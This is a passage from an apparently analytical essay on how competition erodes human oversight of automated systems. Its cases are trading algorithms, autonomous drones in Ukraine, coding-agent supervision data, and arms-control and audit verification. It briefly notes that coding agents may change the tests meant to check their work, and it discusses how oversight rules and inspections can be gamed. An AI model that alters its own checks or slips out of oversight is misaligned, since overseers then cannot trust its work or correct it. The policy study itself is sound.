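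An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable a second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in the hundred largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax on investors of about 50p per £10,000 traded, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

These traders did not all keep their relative positions. Six firms won 82% of the races. The other firms made only about 20% of the successful grabs but had posted 58% of the outdated offers that were grabbed, so money flowed from slower traders to faster ones. The data cover only nine weeks, so they can't show whether the same six firms led in other years.

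If two equally fast firms each had an even chance in every race, each would almost always win between 46% and 54% of a day's 537 races. A balance of power is therefore much safer when it depends on many small contests than when a single coin toss decides everything.

People are too slow to take part in the races. Someone who needs a quarter of a second to react takes at least 25,000 times as long as the usual winning margin. People have lost control of individual trades, but they still control their firms. They write the algorithms, limit how much the algorithms may buy, and decide whether to stay in the business.

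### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, American share prices plunged within minutes. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at one point, or about 9%, but recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators traced the plunge to a fund that was using an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

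The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other researchers dispute how much the program mattered, and prosecutors later partly blamed a London trader who had been placing orders he meant to cancel.

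According to the regulators, the trouble came from how the algorithms reacted to one another, even though each did roughly what its owner had set it to do.

The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. About five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system of price limits later replaced this rule. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole American stock market from a 10% fall to a 7% fall, and such halts occurred four times in March 2020.

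The halts are automatic because a person could hardly have stopped the market in those few seconds. But people wrote the rules in advance, and they can use the pause to find out what is wrong and decide what to do next. They could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. So although people could no longer follow the market, they could still stop it and partly reverse what it had done. A halt also binds every firm at once, so no firm loses profits to its rivals by stopping, as it would if it stopped alone.

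The gradual cost of the speed race drew a much weaker response. In the London data, from five years after the crash, races were still happening once a minute. Regulators in several countries investigated high-frequency trading, but in 2021 Aquilina and colleagues still saw no broad agreement on what, if anything, to do about it.

They favour frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries them all out together. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a firm that was 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival would benefit only when news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or one time in 10,000. It would have little reason to pay for more speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. The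 reform would end the race, but algorithms would still make the individual trading decisions.

The crash led to a new rule within weeks, while a charge of 50p on £10,000 led mostly to inquiries, because it had no date, showed up on no chart and angered no investors. Even the new rule addressed only violent price swings, and nobody proposed it as a way to bring back human traders.

### Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

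Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claimed that drones carry out 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers drones of every kind, and pilots still flew most of them in spring 2026 (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Pilots watch the drone's camera feed and steer by radio, so each side jams the other's signals to cut that link.

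An army can counter jamming and still keep the pilot by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands without any radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that such drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. They also account for 231 of the 650 drone systems that the country authorised for military use between January and September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). The National Guard is only one part of the armed forces, and the 231 systems are designs rather than individual drones, but both figures show that jamming doesn't by itself force an army to take people out of the decision.

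The other answer to jamming is software that completes the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a Ukrainian drone that dozens of military units already use. The pilot flew it by hand, chose a target and waited for the system to lock on. Then he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew the last stretch by itself. Jamming matters much less after lock-on because the drone no longer relies on the pilot's commands. The maker insists that people select the target.

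This kind of help seems to make a large difference. Kirichenko (2025) put the accuracy of small attack drones at 30–50% without AI and around 80% with it, so an army without the software would need between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many drones for the same number of hits. In the two-actor game, a much smaller advantage was enough to make dropping oversight worthwhile. But the drones' advantage comes from letting the software steer, which an army can do while a person still chooses every target. The accuracy figures don't show how much more the army would gain by letting the software choose targets too.

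Russia has moved in the same direction. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the first combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted another type of drone that identified and selected targets by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can now find, choose and strike a target without an operator. A control cable can't reach from Russia to Kyiv, so the pressure towards autonomy is probably greatest in long-range attacks. Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian sources, who know their own side's rules better than Russia's and have a reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons.

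### What people still decide in that war

Officially, Ukraine fields no systems that select and attack targets without a person, and it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Taken literally, the second rule would seem to forbid the drones that steer themselves to the target, so in practice Ukraine most likely draws the line at the choice of target.

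That line may not be very firm. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine had a white paper on military AI but no legislation or regulation behind it. The expert described the human in the loop as more of a safety measure, because software had sometimes misidentified objects. If that is the main reason for keeping people involved, it will weaken as the software improves.

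In June 2026, a report attributed to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without any human part in the final decision. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the report. If it is true, the test was close to a defection, yet it took about two years to become public.

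Small Wars Journal explains why such a step can be hard to see. A drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who or what chose the target. A software update can also give a drone new abilities within a week without changing its appearance. Even a clear-cut switch can therefore be as hard for others to detect as slow drift.

Higher up the chain of command, people still make the decisions but may lose some of their influence over them. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, told Hunder that he wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command, with human commanders still deciding. But if such a system made 600 recommendations an hour, a commander who had to approve them all would have six seconds for each. Tsvok himself said that AI could eventually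 outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. He told AP that tightly integrated systems could be protecting front lines within three to five years, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

Autonomy hasn't given either army an obvious lasting lead. Both had drones with some autonomous guidance by 2025 and are still developing them. But troop numbers, foreign aid and much else also affect who is ahead, so the war can't show the effect of autonomy alone. Each side has mainly responded to the other's drones by jamming them and building better ones of its own. These responses may restore the balance of power, but they don't restore human control over the drones.

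### Why armies may remove people they want to keep

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that senior American officers know AI makes mistakes and firmly believe in keeping people in the loop, although official policy doesn't require it. But he thinks that what works on the battlefield will eventually decide whether people stay in the loop.

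Scharre quoted Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. A less accurate machine can still make more correct decisions than a person if it is fast enough. If it is right 70% of the time and makes three decisions in the time a person needs for one, it gets 2.1 right on average. A person who is right 95% of the time gets 0.95 right. But the machine also gets 0.9 wrong, 18 times as many as the person's 0.05. An army that mostly needs many quick hits might accept that many errors, but it would be reckless to accept them when deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way.

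Air defence is an early example. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode that, once switched on, shoots down incoming missiles without further human action, because several may arrive at once and people react too slowly. Militaries have rarely used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents. In 2003, Patriot air-defence systems were involved in several attacks on friendly forces.

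Scharre expects this area of machine control to grow until thousands of cooperating drones face each other along a whole front. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because an officer can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software could coordinate 10,000 drones directly. People would then be more like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in each move.

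His greatest worry is what he calls a flash war, in which the two sides' systems react to each other and escalate before people understand what is happening. The 2010 stock market crash was similar, but an exchange can halt all trading at once, and people can cancel trades afterwards. No one can halt both armies in the same way, neither can safely stop on its own, and deaths can't be reversed.

Scharre also thought in 2025 that the change would take decades, partly because armies are conservative and can't be sure what works until they fight. AI accounted for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and he preferred to call it a competition to adopt AI well rather than an arms race. He sees value in keeping people in control of war even if AI becomes better at thinking. His estimate may hold for large cooperating swarms, but the latest reports from Ukraine suggest that single drones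 that choose their own targets arrived much sooner.

He thinks the effects on relative strength could go either way. Drones overhead make it hard to gather troops for a surprise attack, which is one reason the front in Ukraine has moved so little. At sea, though, Ukraine neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, against ships worth hundreds of millions. Software also makes strength harder to judge. A general can count the enemy's tanks, but the only sure way to compare two swarm algorithms may be to fight. Two equally strong states could still go to war because each believes its own software is better.

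*Small Wars Journal* describes a path to the same end that looks even more like drift, in which no government chooses to hand over lethal decisions. Commanders at the front might come to treat removing people from those decisions as a practical necessity and do it before their superiors approve a new policy.

### Coding agents

Software companies are under less pressure than armies, but their use of agents is easier to measure. The best data on how users supervise agents come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. It found that experienced users relied more on automatic approval than beginners did and also interrupted more often. Whether this means better supervision is debatable. Anthropic interprets it as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that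 experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The reasons for interrupting support the more cautious reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have similar reasons, only about a third of their interruptions correct the agent's work.

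The agent also decides when to consult its user, so a user who mostly waits for questions lets it choose which decisions reach a human. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This helps if the agent stops at the right moments, but Anthropic warns that it may not.

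Long unsupervised runs are still rare. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study, and the rise to over 45 minutes occurred only among the longest 0.1% of turns. Even these became somewhat shorter after the middle of January 2026. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions that agents took for business customers, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see rival companies' agents or any review that customers did later.

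Anthropic concludes that models could work with more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, users could loosen their oversight a good deal further without waiting for better AI.

The coding-tool company Cursor published figures in the first half of 2026 on its automated reviewer, which checks only actions that existing rules don't cover and blocks about 4% of them. When it blocks an action, it first explains the problem to the agent, which can often find a safer way without asking the user. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. In the rest, the two AI systems settle everything themselves. These figures count interruptions by the software, while Anthropic's count interruptions by the user, so they can't be used to compare how closely the two companies' customers supervise.

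Cursor had its automated reviewer by June, and Anthropic made automated review the default on several plans in August. That fits the idea that rivals loosen oversight at a similar pace, whether because they copy each other or because their users are tired of the same prompts. The data don't show whether the change helped or hurt either company's competitive position. No accident prompted the change, and it caused no public alarm.

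### One operator and her agents

People can approve fewer actions without losing control of the result. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman without formal training in software who used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. The system handled scheduling, payroll, note-taking and other tasks, and she couldn't have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

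She described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code, which then had to pass automated tests. A second agent, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. Then she tried the result on a private copy of the system, and nothing reached the real one without her approval. The agents had no access to real patient and business data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers.

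So she gave up control over how the code was written and over most of the review, but she still decided what went into use and which lessons the agents carried over to later sessions. She couldn't read everything, and doing so is becoming impractical for experts too. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after starting to use agents. Reading all of that would take a full 40-hour week at 250 to 500 lines an hour.

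Programmers have given up this kind of checking before. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN compiler began to translate more readable code into these instructions, and programmers gradually stopped checking every line of its output. They developed tests and proofs for compilers instead, and they didn't lose control of their computers. Ferris and Bonilla point out that the comparison is limited, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what an unclear request means and may change the tests meant to check its work.

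The operator's checks failed in ways she couldn't easily see. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if two of ten checks didn't run and the other eight passed, it would show 100% even though only 80% had been confirmed. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

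She learned to distrust passing tests and recreated known faults to see whether the tests would catch them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from four outside lists of security concerns and rules, the checks covered 69. That is respectable for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the system was secure. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots.

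Her final approval was only as reliable as the evidence she had. She could judge a booking page by trying it, but for backups and audits she depended on reports from other software. A minister who signs what one AI system has drafted and is told by another that all is well would be in the same position, with more at stake.

This is a single case, and the operator helped design the process she described. She also had no competitor racing her to release a new payroll function. The case shows that a person can keep real authority while delegating nearly all of the work, at least for some months, but not that a company under pressure would go to the same trouble.

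### The three cases side by side

| Case | Relative positions | What people still decide | What brought a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Six firms won 82% of races, at the expense of slower traders | Which algorithms to use, their limits, and when the market must stop | A crash that lasted minutes; the slow cost brought mostly inquiries |
| Russia–Ukraine war | No clear lasting lead from autonomy | Usually the target, though for some designs perhaps only the launch | The other side's drones, which led to jamming and better drones |
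| Coding agents | Not measured | Goals, most of the planning, and sometimes what goes into use | Nothing comparable so far |

Each case concerns only one kind of decision, such as a trade, an attack or a piece of code. The firms and armies that automated these decisions still have human directors, generals and ministers, who can change the rules or dismiss whoever wrote the software. Full symmetric drift would erode their control too. Ukraine's planned system for advising every level of command comes closest to this, but it isn't finished.

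All three cases also look worse than they might because the actors were chosen for having automated. If competition pushed ten industries to remove people from decisions and only three gave in, a study of those three would make the pressure seem irresistible. Even within these cases, some actors resisted. The National Guard put most of its drones on cables and kept its pilots, and in more than half of their sessions, Anthropic's experienced users still didn't approve everything automatically.

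The cases also look better than full drift would. The American stock market's regulators weren't racing anyone and could take five weeks to write a rule for halting trading. The exchanges had staff who could tell an absurd price from a reasonable one. If the regulators had drifted along with the traders, trading would still have halted automatically, but the people in charge might have had to rely on the traders' own AI to judge whether it was safe to resume.

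## Whether rivals could agree to keep people in control

No authority can stop rival states all at once, the way an exchange can halt trading, so they would have to agree to restore oversight together. Companies would also need an agreement, unless a government required them to restore oversight.

An agreement to restore human oversight seems to require little sacrifice from rivals. If power is evenly balanced both when all actors oversee their AI and when none does, they can resume oversight together without any of them losing its position. In the two-actor game, each side's payoff would rise from 44 to 50, although both might first need some years to rebuild lost skills.

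### Who would refuse

One side may gain more from autonomy than the other. Suppose that without oversight A's power is 1.5 and B's is 2, so B has 57% of the total. If restoring oversight returned them to an even split, B would lose 7 points of power and regain control that it values at only 6, so it would refuse. But A would gain 13 points, 7 from power and 6 from control. It could offer B something worth 5 points a year, such as cheap chips or the use of a port, for as long as B kept the agreement, and both would be better off.

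An agreement might be easier to reach early, before anyone knows who will gain more. But rivals can be too confident. If each expects to end up with 57%, each values autonomy at 51 points and restraint at 50, so neither signs, even though they can't both be right.

A third actor can also stay out of an agreement. Suppose A, B and C start with equal power, A and B agree to keep oversight, and C drops it, which raises C's power by half. C then has 43% of the total, and A and B have 29% each. Even after subtracting 6 points for lost control, C gets 37, more than the 33 it would get by joining. A and B still do slightly better than the 27 each would get if all three dropped oversight, and together they can still check C. But if dropping oversight tripled an actor's power, C would have 60%, and A and B would probably have to abandon their agreement.

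Finally, an actor can sign an agreement and then cheat. In the repeated game, a patient actor gained from secretly dropping oversight only if its rival took at least nine years to find out. So even slow inspections would deter such an actor, provided they could detect the cheating at all.

### What an inspector could find out

Suppose A and B agree that an officer must approve every strike their AIs propose, and B's inspectors visit one of A's command centres. The inspectors can compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, to check that the software A shows them is the version both sides agreed on. This works only for the machines A lets them see.

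They also need to know whether the system can fire without approval. That may depend on a single setting, which A could change a minute after the inspectors leave. A state that has scrapped its missiles has to build new ones if it changes its mind, but changing a setting would leave no visible sign.

The inspectors could then read the records of past approvals. Suppose the AI proposed 1,000 strikes, 30 of them bad. A careful officer refused exactly those 30. Another officer refused 30 at random, to look careful, and caught about one of the bad ones. Both records show 970 approvals and 30 refusals, so the inspectors couldn't tell from the totals which officer was careful. An officer who approved all 1,000 would also satisfy a rule requiring human approval for every strike.

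The inspectors could tell these officers apart only if they knew which proposals were bad. They would need the intelligence behind each target, which A would be very unlikely to give its rival. The inspectors could instead run a simulation with 20 false targets. An officer who notices 80% of errors would refuse about 16 of them, while one who refuses 3% of proposals at random would usually refuse one or none. But A would probably put its best officers on duty that day. The test also wouldn't show whether officers who refuse too often in real operations lose their posts.

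Nuclear inspectors had firmer evidence, because trained experts on either side can check physical measurements against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads.

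AI has no equivalent, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Methods for working out what happens inside a neural network can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect understanding of the network wouldn't show whether the officer in front of the screen was paying attention.

Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, in which rivals try to lower the risk of conflict by being more open instead of agreeing on limits.

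### Where arms control has worked

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies to find out how their civilian uses affect attempts to limit them. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

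| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Agreements with limited inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and space weapons |

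Inspectors would face the same trade-off with supervised and unsupervised AI as with military and civilian technology, although the two distinctions differ. Supervised AI is hard to tell apart from unsupervised AI, and an organisation that uses AI for everything would have to open everything to inspection. A general agreement on human oversight therefore seems to fall in the dead zone.

A narrower agreement could avoid this problem. If two states promised only that people would decide on nuclear launches, inspectors would have far fewer systems to examine, though those systems are among the most secret that any state has. Politics and the distribution of power also affect agreements, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides them.

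If two rivals each value control enough to keep their oversight whatever the other does, they could safely sign an agreement without inspections, but the agreement would change nothing. Inspections matter most for rivals that would drop oversight without an agreement.

Companies could rely on a neutral inspector more easily than states could, because no army would give a rival's evaluator the access an employee has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that leading AI companies give outside evaluators roughly that access, which Anthropic has begun to do. An evaluator who works in an office for months can see whether people read what they approve, which a visiting inspector can't. But she might also pick up her colleagues' habits and hesitate to report people she has come to know.

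### Making a trigger where drift has none

Other proposals rely on limits and tests within each organisation. Moon and Boudreaux recommend several in their RAND report on human agency. Such limits and tests could set a line that an organisation crosses on a particular day, which slow drift otherwise lacks.

One is a minimum level of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. The rule would apply to decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. Its strictness matters a lot. On the five-person board from earlier, a rule that AI must never be able to pass a motion alone would allow two AI members, while a stricter rule that people must be able to pass a motion even when one of them dissents would allow only one.

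The easiest way around either rule is to appoint people who always vote as the AI recommends. Courts could still enforce the rule much as they enforce a quorum, by declaring a decision void if too few people took part. Anyone who lost money because of the decision would have a reason to sue. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the make-up of coalitions to their measures of AI risk. That would help auditors agree on what to count, but the institute writes standards and doesn't punish anyone.

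A decision can involve the required minimum number of people even if they have little influence on the result. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want evaluations of agency, which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. Current evaluations examine what AI can do and whether it is safe, but don't test for these effects.

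An auditor could, for example, take 200 past decisions and give committees the AI's briefing for a random half and only the original documents for the rest. Suppose the committees chose the AI's preferred option in 80% of cases with the briefing and 50% without it. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the briefing probably influenced them. To tell whether that influence was harmful, the auditor would also have to judge which choices better served the committees' own aims, because the AI may have been right.

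An organisation could game such an audit by choosing which decisions the auditor sees, or by telling the AI to write more balanced briefings during the test. If the organisation pays the auditor and can replace her, she has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or insurer could appoint her instead, and could raise fees or demand changes if the results got worse. The auditor will miss slow change unless she compares each result with a fixed starting point, as with the alarm that sounds below 70%. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking human participation over time.

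The most direct way to test whether people can take over from an AI is to switch it off. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decisions, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that office workers need regular practice without AI, as pilots need to fly without autopilot. A supermarket chain could turn off its ordering system for a week in ten of its 200 shops and count the products missing from the shelves. If 2% are normally missing, a rise to 5% would show that staff can take over, but a rise to 40% would show that they can't.

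A chain that knew the date of a test could bring back retired buyers for the week, and one that chose which shops were tested could pick its ten easiest. Surprise tests and random selection would make both much harder. If a tenth of a ministry's many departments can no longer work unaided, a random test of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but a test of 20 that the ministry picks itself may well include none.

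Staff practise working without the AI while it is switched off, so the test also partly restores the ability it measures. Tests cost money, however, and a company will want to hold fewer if its competitors hold none. A domestic regulator could impose them on all companies at once. States would be more reluctant to share their results, since an enemy could learn from a failed test that attacking the data centres could paralyse the government. Two rivals could hold tests in the same week so that neither gained an advantage, but each would have trouble confirming that the other had switched anything off.

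All these proposals need someone to set a limit and respond when an organisation crosses it. The exact limit may matter less than having one, since the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games cooperated far better when they knew where the threshold was. Finding someone competent to respond may be harder. The World Economic Forum notes that the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the bloc's AI law, has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

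Rivals could also threaten to respond to defection themselves. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. But if oversight gradually erodes everywhere at once, no state makes such a bid, so nothing would trigger the sabotage.

### What America and China have promised each other

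On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or penalties. It was also easy to make, because neither side gains much from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

The statement covered the decision itself and didn't limit AI systems that judge whether an attack is under way or prepare the president's options. If a president had six minutes to choose among three AI-written options, a human would still decide, but the AI system that chose those options would have much of the influence over the decision.

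Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that both leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

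A rule covering "any military decision" is much broader than one covering "major military actions". A drone that picks out one soldier on its own breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second, and thousands of such attacks could decide a battle even if none of them were major. A person who approves everything also counts as "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

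Bessent presented the promise as separate from the two countries' competition over AI. That separation may hold for a decision to start a war, where an hour's delay is often bearable. It is less plausible for air defence or drone combat, where an army that waits for a person to decide may lose.

China and the US had already agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would be little use against a gradual erosion of oversight, which may produce no incident for either side to report.

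### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have also tried to agree on binding rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, through talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they did not commit to binding rules, although the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026.

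Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted such rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

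The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop an agreement that all the others want. Even if each of the 128 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it is only 28%. A state that expects to gain more than others from autonomous weapons has the strongest reason to block the text.

Willing countries could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. That treaty reduced the use of landmines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out the states whose restraint matters most to the balance of power, and its members might do without a weapon that their strongest rivals have.

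### Europe's rules on human oversight

The European Union can regulate its own market without a rival's consent. Article 14 of its AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. Overseers must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

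A common rule removes the disadvantage of taking a precaution alone, as a helmet rule would have done for Schelling's hockey players. If every bank that lends in Europe has to pay for human review, none loses business to another by paying for it. Foreign companies that sell there have to comply too. But the Act exempts military AI, where rivalry is fiercest, and its high-risk list omits ordinary business decisions such as a supermarket's stock orders, where much of the slowest drift away from human control occurs.

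The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows how hard it is to require real review. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators require a reviewer with the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data, so a token signature isn't enough. An official can confirm the authority from a job description, but the knowledge is harder to check and may fade without the job description changing.

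Even skilled reviewers miss errors. The same article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made mistakes about 55% of the time, either following faulty prompts or overlooking problems the automation had missed, even though they had the information to catch the error. The World Economic Forum wants the law to require a demonstrated ability to override a system. Such a requirement would be closer to a switch-off test than to a rule about who signs.

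### Promises to slow down

Some recent promises are about how fast AI improves rather than how much people oversee it. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

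The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

A waiting period could do more. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects that applying this rule to every model while AI was speeding up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two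 months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Slower AI progress doesn't by itself keep people in charge, because organisations can still hand more decisions to the models they already have. A slowdown delays the point at which giving AI autonomy is worth the loss of control, but it doesn't change what actors will want to do when they reach that point. Actors who promise to keep people in charge must also give up more to keep that promise as AI improves.

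A waiting period comes closest to serving both purposes, because people can study a model before it helps to build the next one. This is relevant to Critch's worry that small errors multiply over long chains of redesign. But the wait only helps if people use it to check the model, and a company that did nothing for 90 days would still comply.

Promises about the speed of AI development are probably easier to verify than promises about oversight. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and few companies can do it, whereas thousands of organisations decide how closely to check their AI. The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would give inspectors something physical to count. Inspectors might still miss smuggled chips or algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

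Anthropic made its promises alone, which is risky if rivals don't follow. Amodei argues that they often do. He writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This could work for practices that talented engineers care about, but it is hard to see it influencing an army, or a supermarket chain whose job applicants don't ask how it orders stock.

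Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

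A joint return to oversight seemed to demand little of either side because two equal rivals that both put people back in charge would stay equal. An agreement to stop adding chips would lock in the gap between unequal rivals. The United States has about seven times China's share of recent AI computing power, so it could accept a freeze more easily than China could. China might ask for some of America's chips in return, but Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates.
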